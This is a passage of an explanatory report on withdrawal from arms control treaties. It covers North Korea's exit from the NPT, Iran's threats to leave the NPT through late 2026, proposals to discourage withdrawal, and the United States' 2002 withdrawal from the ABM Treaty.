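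Building such facilities was not in itself a violation. Bunn and Rhinelander explain that governments have usually read the NPT as allowing its members to produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium if they declare the material, accept inspection and do not use it in weapons. A party can therefore lawfully come close to building a bomb and withdraw from the treaty before taking the last steps. North Korea broke the rules by concealing material and refusing access, but a state that declared its material and accepted inspection could have lawfully built the same reactor and plant.

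It is less clear how much North Korea gained from the technology it could get as a member. Bunn and Rhinelander accuse it of exploiting equipment and knowledge from countries that trusted its promises. But they report that it modeled the Yongbyon reactor on a British one whose design was public, that its natural uranium probably came largely from its own mines, and that Soviet nuclear help began in the 1950s. Membership seems to have helped North Korea more by giving it time. It was a party for more than six years without full inspections, and for another decade it limited what inspectors could see.

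When North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, it already had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the used fuel it had unloaded in 1994. These shortened its breakout time, the time a state needs to obtain the forbidden capability once it stops complying. It still had to separate the plutonium and make a working device. Its first test came three years and nine months after the announcement, but by 2005 Pyongyang had claimed several times to be making weapons from its plutonium.

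The notice period did some good in 1993. In 91 days the IAEA made its finding, the Security Council made its appeal, and American negotiators obtained the suspension, although inspectors never reached the two disputed sites. In 2003 other governments had one day's notice by North Korea's count and three months' by the treaty's, and no inspectors were in the country during that time. But they had been warned earlier, when the agency reported the plutonium discrepancy ten years before and when North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December 2002, nineteen days before it announced it was leaving.

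## Iran's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iran has threatened several times since 2025 to leave the NPT, but by 6 December 2026 it had not given the notice that Article X requires. It ratified the treaty in 1970 and would be the second state to leave, after North Korea. Most of its recent threats followed attacks by other states on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection.

### The strikes, the sanctions and the war

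On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is far above what power reactors need and close to weapons grade.

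Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), 221 of the 223 lawmakers present voted for it. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. A day later, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025), Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran remained committed to the NPT and its safeguards agreement, and that the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, would handle cooperation with the inspectors. The law is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the safeguards agreement obliges Iran to admit inspectors for as long as it belongs to the NPT, and a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. In practice, Iran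 had partly suspended its obligations while remaining in the NPT.

The next dispute concerned UN sanctions, which a 2015 agreement had lifted in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The agreement let the other participants restore the sanctions through a procedure known as snapback, which Britain, France and Germany started in August 2025. On 14 September Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, warned that leaving the NPT was one of Iran's options if they went ahead, according to Tabnak's *Exiting NPT among Iran's parliament options if snapback activated* (2025). The sanctions returned two weeks later. The committee's spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, then announced that it had agreed on a draft withdrawal bill, but GNA's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025) notes that the draft was not yet on parliament's agenda.

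The United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign on 28 February 2026. About a month into the war, The Express Tribune's *Iran weighing possible withdrawal from Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) reported that the campaign had killed more than 1,900 people, including the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iranian media reported that parliament would fast-track a withdrawal bill "with triple urgency". But the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* notes that parliament had not met in person since the strikes began, and it was unclear when it would.

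In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to start peace talks. Three weeks later the United States accused Iran of attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and both sides resumed their strikes, according to *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. By late November the fighting had died down again without a settlement.

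### Where the threat stands

Lawmakers revived the idea in September 2026, when they submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's Presiding Board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Later that month the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider it, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Iran Has Prepared Several Bills on Leaving the NPT* (2026) reports that Azizi said on 23 November that members had drafted and registered several such bills. He said parliament was ready to act urgently once the country's authorities reached agreement, which implies that it is waiting for others to decide.

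Iranian politicians disagree about who decides whether to leave the treaty. In September 2025 the lawmaker Shahbaz Hasanpour said that the Supreme National Security Council would decide and parliament would state its position afterwards, according to Iran International, a broadcaster based abroad. Two months later, Iran International reported, another lawmaker said that parliament had the legal authority to withdraw from treaties, although he expected the two bodies to coordinate. Azizi's remarks suggest that Hasanpour described more accurately how the decision is made in practice. The Guardian Council can also veto any bill that parliament passes, and no withdrawal can proceed without the Supreme Leader's approval.

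Pezeshkian, who heads the Supreme National Security Council, said in 2025 that Iran would not leave the treaty. Ebrahim Rezaei replied that parliament was independent but conceded that withdrawal "requires national consensus" (Eghtesad Online, 2025).

A law alone would not take Iran out of the treaty, because the government would still have to give three months' notice under Article X. If it had sent its notice on 7 December 2026, Iran would have remained bound until 7 March 2027.

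Iranian officials made differing statements about withdrawal in the autumn of 2026. On 1 November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, suggested that Iran could leave the treaty if military action against it resumed. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that in mid-November a senior lawmaker named Qashqavi called withdrawal a serious national demand. The Foreign Ministry said on the same day that Iran would meet its obligations as long as it was a party.

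The clearest official statement came on 23 November, when the ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, was asked about withdrawal. He said the ministry had received no word of any decision, according to Sputnik's *Iran Is Still a Party to the NPT and Has Not Decided to Withdraw* (2026), but acknowledged that the media, experts and the public were discussing the idea.

That discussion is tied to a second one, about what Iranians call the nuclear doctrine, the country's declared policy of not building nuclear weapons. On 21 November Araghchi said that the doctrine had not changed. Two weeks later, at a forum in Doha, he hinted that it might, according to *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026). *Ahora es una pregunta legítima* (RT en Español, 2026) quotes him in Spanish as saying that the matter is now "a legitimate question". The doctrine is a separate commitment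 from the treaty, but Iran could not lawfully abandon the doctrine while still bound by the treaty.

On 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna was still relying on the treaty. It argued that neither the NPT nor any other binding instrument limits enrichment to 3 percent, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on 'inalienable' right to enrichment* (2026). The word "inalienable" comes from Article IV of the NPT, which recognizes the parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy. A government that had given notice of withdrawal could still have cited Article IV during the three-month notice period, but it would have been invoking a right it was about to give up. A notice would also be hard to hide, since it has to go to every other party.

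### Whether the attacks meet the clause

If Iran does give notice, it will presumably cite the attacks on its nuclear sites, which were plainly extraordinary events. In the 1960s, Rusk named the outbreak of war as a qualifying event, and in this case the wars included the bombing of plants that Iran had placed under international inspection. The attacks have also already happened, so Iran would not need to rely on a predicted danger.

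The Security Council's response to an earlier attack supports the link to the treaty's subject matter. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. The Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favor. The resolution called the attack a serious threat to the agency's entire safeguards system, which it described as the foundation of the NPT. Anyone who accepts that description will find it difficult to argue that bombing safeguarded plants is unrelated to the treaty's subject. Iran can also argue that inspection is a bargain. Iran let the agency record where its nuclear material was, and the inspected sites then became targets. Baghaei made a version of this argument in October, saying that Iran had fully honored its commitments since 1970 and had still come under military attack, as Sputnik's Persian service (2026)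 reported.

One of the opponents' answers is that the NPT never promised its members safety from attack. The UN Charter contains the general ban on force, while the NPT governs who may possess nuclear weapons, which a conventional air raid does not change. When Ebrahim Rezaei complained in March that the treaty had failed to protect Iran from nuclear-armed powers, he was therefore expecting protection that it does not offer. But this argument is weaker than it seems, because the event that Article X requires need not be a violation of the treaty.

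Another objection is that Iran was itself in breach of its obligations. The IAEA's board had found it in non-compliance the day before the first attack, so Baghaei's claim of full compliance is not credible. But the attacker still chose to attack, and a safeguards violation does not by itself give other states a right to bomb. As with North Korea, Article X does not bar Iran from citing events that its own breach helped to cause.

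Iran's timing is harder to defend. The country stayed in the treaty for more than a year after the strikes of June 2025, and Mohsen Rezaei spoke of leaving only if hostilities resumed. Other governments could argue from this that the attacks did not jeopardize Iran's supreme interests. Iran could reply, with stronger support from the text, that the clause sets no deadline. The negotiators of 1963 dropped Harriman's proposal to require notice within a few months of the event, and a government should hardly lose its right to withdraw because it tried diplomacy first.

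The other reasons Iranian politicians have given are much weaker. Ebrahim Rezaei said that membership had brought "no benefit", but the withdrawal clause requires an event, and disappointment with the treaty is not one. The return of UN sanctions was an event related to Iran's nuclear programme, but if it counted, every attempt to enforce the rules would give the violator a ground for leaving. The same objection applied to North Korea's complaint about inspectors in 1993.

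Good faith would be the hardest test for Iran to meet. In the post in which he argued for withdrawal, Ebrahim Rezaei denied any intention of producing a bomb. If that is true, Iran would face the same problem as North Korea in 2003, since a state with peaceful aims gains little from leaving except freedom from inspection. Iran could claim that inspection itself had become dangerous because it exposed the sites to attack. That reason would at least fit Iran's stated purpose, whereas North Korea's did not fit its own. Iran has a better case than North Korea had in 1993 or 2003, because it can point to bombed nuclear plants, while North Korea cited a military exercise and a feared attack. Other governments still could not tell from the strength of Iran's legal case what it intended to do next.

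### Why threatening may be worth more than leaving

A state that threatens to leave the treaty keeps the benefits of membership and can ask for something in return for staying. Once it leaves, it loses that leverage. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal won it direct talks with the United States. Iran has been able to threaten withdrawal without giving notice, just by letting lawmakers draft bills.

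This arrangement also lets parliament make the threat while the Foreign Ministry reassures other governments that Iran keeps its obligations, without either committing the Supreme Leader to anything. When a reporter asked Baghaei in October whether the ministry meant to use the bill as leverage against the IAEA, he answered that the debate in Iran was very serious, which neither endorsed the threat nor dismissed it.

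Iran would lose several things by leaving the NPT, including the legal argument its Vienna mission was making in December, because a state outside the treaty cannot claim rights under Article IV. That argument is already weaker than the mission admits. Security Council resolutions from before 2015 ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, and the United States and the European governments hold that the snapback brought them back into force. Iran, Russia and China reject this. If the Western reading is right, the mission was correct that no binding instrument sets a 3 percent limit, but only because the resolutions don't allow Iran to enrich at all. They would also still bind Iran after it left the NPT, so withdrawal would not make its enrichment lawful.

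Iran would also risk its standing with Russia and China. Araghchi said publicly that both oppose a change in Iran's nuclear doctrine (Naharnet, *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine*, 2026). In September, Melnikova wrote in *An Early Iranian Exit From the NPT Should Not Be Expected* (2026) that neither supported withdrawal. Russia and China can each veto new Security Council measures against Iran, and Iran would need those vetoes most just after giving notice of withdrawal. Baghaei insisted that Iran consults its friends but decides for itself. That November, President Donald Trump said he had discussed keeping nuclear weapons from Iran with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen.

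Behrooz Bayat, a nuclear expert and former IAEA consultant, told the German broadcaster DW that other governments would almost certainly take a withdrawal as a signal of Iran's intentions. Iran also has less to gain from a legal right to stop inspections, because it has already largely stopped them at its most sensitive sites. The IAEA reported in late 2025 that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material at the bombed sites, meaning that it could no longer confirm how much was there or where it had gone.

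Iran's threat to leave the treaty loses force with repetition. Iran threatened to leave if the sanctions returned, but stayed when they did. In November 2025, after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution, a lawmaker said that a final decision might come within days, but none did. There is little sign that the current threat has deterred anyone either. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) attributed the reduced prospect of a new full-scale attack to the result of the American midterm elections. If its threats no longer work, Iran may eventually have to either withdraw or drop the threat, and some of the pressure to withdraw is domestic. By November, members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, had joined the calls to reconsider membership, according to Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate*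 (2026).

### Whether notice would invite an attack

The three months' notice was meant to give other states time to respond, and one possible response is force. If Iran gave notice, Israel and the United States would know when its promise not to build nuclear weapons would end. Both have already gone to war over the possibility that Iran would build them. If they expected Iran to start on that date, they would have a reason to strike earlier, while the treaty still bound Iran and they could call any weapons work a violation.

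A withdrawal notice from Iran would not make an attack on the country lawful. Article X permits withdrawal, and the right of self-defense in the UN Charter applies to armed attacks, not to withdrawal from a treaty. But governments that condemned the earlier strikes might say less about one that followed a notice, and a hesitant American president might find it easier to justify.

Past cases are a limited guide to whether a withdrawal notice would provoke an attack. Nobody attacked North Korea when it announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003, and the United States came closer to striking in 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor fuel. This suggests that attackers pay more attention to physical steps towards a bomb than to legal ones. But North Korea could retaliate against Seoul with artillery and, unlike Iran, had not just been through two bombing campaigns. Iraq stayed in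 the NPT after the 1981 attack on its reactor and pursued a bomb in secret, which gave it more cover than a withdrawal notice would have.

Giving three months' notice of withdrawal would be dangerous for Iran whether it could build a nuclear weapon quickly or slowly. In November 2026 an Iranian lawmaker claimed that the country could build one in a very short time if it decided to, according to a Sputnik headline. If that were so, a government that wanted a bomb would do better to build it first and announce its exit afterwards than to warn its enemies in advance. If the strikes did enough damage to slow the work, notice would expose Iran for even longer. Mohsen Rezaei's version of the threat reduces the danger because Iran would leave only after a new attack, when the notice could provoke much less than it could in a lull.

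### Attempts to make leaving costlier

Governments began looking for ways to discourage withdrawal soon after North Korea left the treaty. In 2004 France and Germany submitted papers to the committee preparing the next NPT Review Conference, which the parties hold about every five years. France wanted a departing state to lose the use of nuclear material and equipment it had acquired from other countries while a member. That December an expert panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended that any notice of withdrawal trigger an immediate check on whether the state had complied with the treaty, ordered by the Security Council if necessary.

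The most detailed plan came from Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005. In *Concrete Steps to Improve the Nonproliferation Regime* (2009) and other papers, he proposed that the Security Council adopt a general resolution before the next crisis, binding on all states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Any state that the IAEA found in non-compliance would have to give inspectors wider access than its ordinary agreement provides until the agency had settled the open questions, and accept safeguards that would continue if it left the NPT. If the state gave notice of withdrawal before the agency had cleared it, the Council would treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace and security, the finding that allows it to impose sanctions or authorize force.

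A non-nuclear state's safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as the state is a party, so inspectors lose their right to enter on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Continuing safeguards would close this gap. The IAEA also has an older kind of agreement, which covers particular plants and materials and does not depend on NPT membership. Goldschmidt wanted to put a violator's facilities under such agreements while it was still a party.

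He favored acting in advance because a rule that names no country is easier to adopt than one aimed at a state with allies on the Council, and because it would shorten the debate when a state gave notice of withdrawal. The rule would have covered Iran, given the board's finding of June 2025. But the Council would still have had to vote on any sanctions or force that the general resolution did not already specify, and any permanent member could have vetoed them.

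The Council took up parts of this agenda in Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously on 24 September 2009 at a meeting chaired by President Barack Obama. It promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the events the departing state cites, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also urged nuclear exporters to require that safeguards continue on the goods they supply even if the buyer's safeguards agreement ends, and encouraged them to reserve a right to demand those goods back.

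The resolution's wording imposes little. The Council "urges" and "encourages" exporters, and it commits itself only to address a notice of withdrawal, which it could do by holding a meeting. The resolution does not mention sanctions for withdrawal or call withdrawal a threat to peace.

Export conditions would also do little in Iran's case. They could cover the power reactor at Bushehr, which Russia built and fuels. But Iran produced its most sensitive uranium stockpile with centrifuges it developed from designs bought from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Because no government supplied those centrifuges, none can ask for them back.

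The Review Conferences have added no binding rule on withdrawal. The 2005 conference ended without a substantive agreement. The 2010 final document recorded that numerous states wanted violators to remain accountable after leaving and saw merit in return clauses, but this passage was in a part that the conference's president issued on his own responsibility and that the parties as a whole had not endorsed. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to agree on a final document for reasons unrelated to withdrawal. The first broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the second when Russia objected to language on a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. The 2026 conference, held after the war in Iran had begun, left Article X unchanged.

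Even a successful conference could not have changed the withdrawal clause. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five recognized nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board, and it then binds only the states that ratify it. Conference documents need consensus, so a state considering withdrawal can block proposals on the rules for withdrawing. Iran and many other non-aligned governments have opposed new conditions on withdrawal, which they see as an attempt to rewrite a right the treaty already grants. They add that the nuclear powers want to tighten the obligations of others while neglecting their own promise to disarm. This criticism has some merit, because the burden of a stricter exit rule would fall almost entirely on the parties without nuclear weapons.

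A binding Security Council resolution would avoid both obstacles, but it would need the consent of the five permanent members, which prefer to judge each case by their own interests. China protected North Korea from a stronger demand in 1993, and Russia and China now dispute whether the restored sanctions on Iran are valid. An automatic rule would take that discretion away from them and from the United States, whose representative at the 2005 conference called withdrawal a sovereign right.

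## The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2001 to 2002

On 13 June 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted defenses against long-range missiles. It was the first state to complete a withdrawal under a supreme-interest clause. Unlike North Korea, it did not break the treaty before leaving, and it said openly that it wanted to develop systems the treaty prohibited.

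### Why the treaty limited defenses

The treaty grew out of the idea that defenses can make nuclear war more likely. Each superpower deterred the other by remaining able to destroy it even after a surprise attack. If one side built a shield, the other would add missiles to get through it, and the first would then want more interceptors. A partial shield would also be most useful to the side that struck first, because it would only have to stop the other side's few surviving missiles. The two governments therefore agreed to leave themselves open to retaliation. They signed the treaty on 26 May 1972, along with their first agreement limiting offensive missiles.

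Article I prohibited a defense of the whole national territory. Each party could protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, while the United States built one in North Dakota and shut it down within months. Article V barred both parties from developing or testing systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, so its restrictions applied long before a system was ready to deploy.

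By the late 1990s many American politicians worried less about Russia's missiles than about the few that North Korea, Iran or Iraq might one day have. According to Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, President Clinton tried to get Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could put 100 interceptors at a single site in Alaska, but Russia refused. George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, wanted several layers of defense that could attack a missile at every stage of its flight.

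### Planned tests that the treaty would have barred

Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told senators on 12 July 2001 that the testing programme would probably conflict with the treaty "in months rather than in years", according to *Wolfowitz Says U.S. Will Move Beyond ABM Treaty* (2001). He said, for example, that the Pentagon planned to start building test facilities in Alaska in April 2002. It also wanted to test whether the Aegis radars on Navy ships could track long-range missiles, and to combine data from missile defense radars with data from radars meant for short-range missiles.

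The Alaskan plan included five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, near Fairbanks. Gronlund and Wright report in *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy* that officials also described the facilities as a possible "emergency defense" against a few missiles from northeast Asia. The treaty allowed each party two ranges for launching test interceptors, and the United States already had two, at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and in New Mexico. A Pentagon spokesman told VOA that there were no current plans to launch anything from Fort Greely. This was unusual for a test range, but the site was a plausible place from which to defend the country. According to the Arms Control Association, Wolfowitz said a central issue was whether a test site "becomes illegal if you harbor the intention" of making it operational.

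The radar tests conflicted with the treaty more plainly. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed three tracking tests that would have violated it. In one, Kile reports, an Aegis ship would have tracked an interceptor while a radar in California tracked the target missile. The treaty barred sea-based radars from such work and allowed the California radar to do it only at an agreed test range. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the missile defense programme, later said that one planned radar test never took place because the treaty "specifically prohibited" it, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Date set for work on missile defense* reports.

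Critics suspected the administration of seeking a conflict with the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, Kadish told a House subcommittee on 14 June 2001 that the treaty "hasn't prevented us from doing what we need to do", at least "per se". A month later, according to the State Department's International Information Programs, Senator Carl Levin said Congress was hearing for the first time that a conflict was expected within months. The Pentagon's compliance group found no conflict in the tests planned through the end of September. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) noted that officials had only recently added the Aegis ship to a February 2002 test as an observer. It called this and the construction in Alaska technical violations.

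The critics' objection about the timing was reasonable, but Kadish had been answering a question about the system inherited from Clinton. Wolfowitz complained that its designers had stayed within the treaty by ignoring sea, air and space systems. The treaty did conflict with work on ship-based interceptors and a laser carried by a Boeing 747, because it barred the Pentagon from testing them against targets that imitated long-range missiles.

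### The talks with Russia and the notice

Bush and President Vladimir Putin met four times between June and November 2001. At Genoa in July they linked the treaty's future to further cuts in offensive weapons, and observers expected a bargain in which Russia would accept amendments and both countries would reduce their arsenals. In September the Russian defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, said that changes to the treaty were possible if the ban on a nationwide missile defense remained intact.

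The Bush administration wanted the United States and Russia to leave the treaty together. Russian officials complained that they had learned almost nothing about the planned missile defense system, and they expected talks on a new framework to take at least a year. In August 2001 John Bolton, the under-secretary of state for arms control, reportedly told them they had until November, although the White House denied that this was an ultimatum.

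The talks broke down over testing around the time of a summit in Washington and Crawford, Texas, on 13 to 15 November. According to Kile, Russia would not allow unrestricted tests and wanted to examine the American programme item by item, which the administration thought would give Moscow a veto. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Decision to Withdraw From the ABM Treaty* reports Putin as saying that Russia would have amended the treaty to accommodate American testing. Both accounts may be true, since Russia could approve particular tests while the United States wanted to be free to run tests it had not yet designed. Such an amendment is hard to write because a state that is still exploring a technology cannot easily list the tests it will need.

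Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13* (2001) reproduces the notice, which went to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the Soviet successor states that had taken part in the treaty's work. Putin called the decision "mistaken" but accepted that the treaty permitted it. He said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defenses.

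The United States continued to observe the treaty during the six months' notice. Construction of the missile defense silos at Fort Greely, due to start in April, was therefore delayed by about two months. The Southeast Missourian's *Work on missile defense silos will begin June 14* gives the new start date, one day after the withdrawal took effect. Wolfowitz had told Congress that the Pentagon expected to identify conflicts with the treaty six months in advance, so it could plan its tests around the notice.

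Russia used the notice period to secure a written agreement on offensive weapons, although Bush had at first preferred an informal one. On 24 May 2002 Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012.

### An extraordinary event or a change of policy

In its notice, the United States based its withdrawal on threats from third parties. It said that since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. These developments were clearly related to the subject matter of the treaty, because a ban on missile defense leaves a country more vulnerable when more states can reach it with missiles.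 Wolfowitz counted 28 countries with ballistic missiles, up from nine in 1972.

The extraordinary event is harder to identify. The spread of missiles over thirty years was a trend rather than an event. The best candidate was North Korea's 1998 launch of a missile over Japan, which surprised American intelligence because the missile had a third stage. President Clinton responded by trying to amend the treaty. Bush faced much the same facts and chose to leave it, which suggests that the main change was in American policy.

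Bush also cited the attacks of 11 September 2001. They were extraordinary and made leaving easier at home, but they cannot explain his decision, because he had already said in August that he would give notice "at a time convenient to America". Nor would any missile defense have stopped the hijackers, who used airliners.

The clause also requires that the events "have jeopardized" the state's supreme interests. In July Wolfowitz had described the long-range threat to American cities as "a matter of years, not decades, away". On a strict reading, a threat still years away had not yet jeopardized those interests. The administration could fairly reply that a defense takes years to build, so a country that waited until hostile missiles were ready would have no protection against them.

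The United States had interpreted the clause broadly from the start. Christol (2002), in *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration*, recalls a 1972 American statement that failure to agree on further arms limits within five years would be a basis for withdrawal. On that view, even the absence of an agreement could count as an extraordinary event. Christol describes these as limits on defensive arms, but the statement concerned offensive arms.

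Other lawyers looked for grounds outside the clause. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong* argued that the treaty had ended with the Soviet Union in December 1991, because no successor state could carry out all its obligations. The international lawyer Rein Müllerson, in *The ABM Treaty* (2001), written before the American notice, called such claims a misreading of elementary rules on how states succeed one another. The United States gave its notice under Article XV, the treaty's withdrawal clause, a step that would have been pointless if the treaty had already lapsed.

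Müllerson took the argument from changed circumstances more seriously. He wrote that mutual assured destruction had depended on the ideological hostility between the two countries as well as on their arsenals, and he asked why they should stay able to destroy each other once that hostility had ended. He also cited a 1998 case in which the European Court of Justice upheld the suspension of a trade agreement with Yugoslavia because of the war there, although the agreement had an exit clause requiring six months' notice. Under that ruling, a state can rely on changed circumstances even if the treaty has an exit clause.

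The end of the Cold War fits the law on changed circumstances better than the supreme-interest clause, because friendlier relations with Russia might make the treaty obsolete but hardly jeopardized American interests. In *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, in May 2001, Kirgis thought Bush was preparing to argue changed circumstances, which would have required him to meet all the conditions of the Vienna Convention. Bush used the clause instead, so he did not have to show that those conditions were met.

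Other lawyers responded to Kirgis in an exchange published by the American Society of International Law. André de Hoogh noted that in 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia had questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the NPT. He asked why the world's most powerful state should not face the same question, since threats to its security must be less serious than those to a small state's. David Sloss, who had worked on the North Korean case in the American government, replied that the three governments had applied political pressure but had not, as he remembered it, challenged North Korea's right to judge its own interests. In their joint statement of April 1993, the governments did question North Korea's reasons, as de Hoogh said, but they did not call the withdrawal unlawful, which supports Sloss.

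Cédric van Assche proposed a compromise in which a state may judge the danger for itself but a court may determine whether any extraordinary event has occurred. This would restrain bad faith, but the treaty's wording offers little support for it, because "if it decides" applies to the events as well as the danger. There was also no court available to make that determination. De Hoogh noted that the United States no longer accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and Müllerson considered an impartial judge of superpower arms treaties purely hypothetical.

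Ahlström found the American reasons for withdrawing no more persuasive than North Korea's. That judgment seems too harsh, because the United States had not caused the events it cited and probably believed that the threat was growing. But if a gradual change in third states' weapons is enough to justify withdrawal, almost any party to an arms control treaty can find a reason to leave after a few decades. Kirgis warned that if Russia acquiesced in the American reasons, they might become a precedent for other treaties with the same clause. Russia criticized the decision but did not dispute its legality.

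### Who in Washington could decide

The U.S. Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but does not mention ending one. On 15 November 2001, the day the Crawford summit ended, two Justice Department lawyers, Yoo and Delahunty, gave the White House an opinion titled *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (2001). They concluded that the president could suspend the articles that restricted missile defense tests, with or without Russia's consent.

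They reasoned that the Constitution gives the president the whole executive power, which includes the conduct of foreign relations. They treated the Senate's role in making treaties as an exception that should be read narrowly, so any treaty power the Constitution does not mention, such as the power to terminate, stays with the president. They concluded that the president may also suspend a treaty, since that is a smaller step than terminating it.

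Yoo and Delahunty added that this power did not depend on whether the suspension was lawful under international law. Russia had not committed a material breach, so a suspension without its consent would probably have put the United States in breach. Bush did not need this power, because the withdrawal clause gave him a lawful way to free the whole missile defence programme from the treaty's limits. In January 2009, the Justice Department disowned the claim of an unlimited power to suspend treaties.

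The opposing argument is that a president cannot end a treaty alone, because the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, like statutes, which a president cannot repeal. Early practice supports this argument. University of Michigan Law School's *Treaty Exit* says that Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and that Thomas Jefferson wrote three years later that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty. Presidents began regularly ending treaties on their own authority in the 1920s and 1930s.

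The Supreme Court had a chance to decide whether a president can end a treaty without Congress in 1979, after President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan and Senator Barry Goldwater sued. The Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Four justices considered the dispute a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed but thought the case premature, because Congress had taken no official action against the termination. His opinion left open what would happen if Congress formally opposed a president.

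In 2001 Senate Democrats prepared a provision requiring congressional approval for tests that would violate the treaty, but dropped it after 11 September to show unity on national security. Some of them still objected in public. After Bush gave notice, Senator Levin said the decision was likely to start a costly cycle of offensive and defensive weapons, Christol reports. In June 2002 thirty-two members of the House, led by Dennis Kucinich, sued to stop the withdrawal. That December a federal court dismissed the suit because the members lacked standing and the case raised a political question.

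A president could therefore take the United States out of an arms control treaty without a vote. In 1963 Harriman had told Gromyko that the Senate would insist on a right to withdraw, but including that right in a treaty gave senators no say over its use. In South Africa, by contrast, the High Court ruled in 2017 that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and ordered it to revoke its notice of withdrawal.

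### Russia's response and the end of START II

On 14 June 2002 Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II. This 1993 agreement would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia had ratified it in 2000 on condition that the United States kept to the ABM Treaty. In *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, Boese (2002) judged the announcement more symbolic than substantive, because the agreement had never entered into force and the US and Russian presidents had just signed the Moscow Treaty. That treaty set lower limits on warheads but did not ban putting several on one land-based missile.

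Some Russian politicians reacted angrily. Bellona (2002) reported that Dmitry Rogozin, head of the foreign affairs committee of Russia's lower house, called the American withdrawal a big political mistake. The government showed little concern. Ivanov had said in December that it would be "senseless" to spend heavily on an arms race over an American defense that was still a "myth".

Kile suggests further reasons for Putin's restraint. Russia's nuclear forces were shrinking for lack of money, so the country needed an agreement that reduced the American arsenal too. Putin also wanted better economic relations and a larger say in European security. Secretary of State Colin Powell took the mild reaction as proof that there would be no arms race. But General Anatoly Kvashnin, chief of the Russian general staff, warned that the withdrawal could lead to a new round of the arms race.

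On 1 March 2018 Putin presented new strategic weapons and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included Sarmat, a heavy missile that can fly over the South Pole, and Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres towards its target at hypersonic speed. He also presented Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Russia declared the first Avangard missiles operational in December 2019 and announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025.

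### What the United States built

In December 2002, six months after the treaty ended, Bush ordered the Pentagon to have a working missile defense by 2004. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the first ten interceptors were to go to Fort Greely and to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, with ten more in 2005. Fort Greely, the test site that Wolfowitz had found hard to classify, thus became an operational site.

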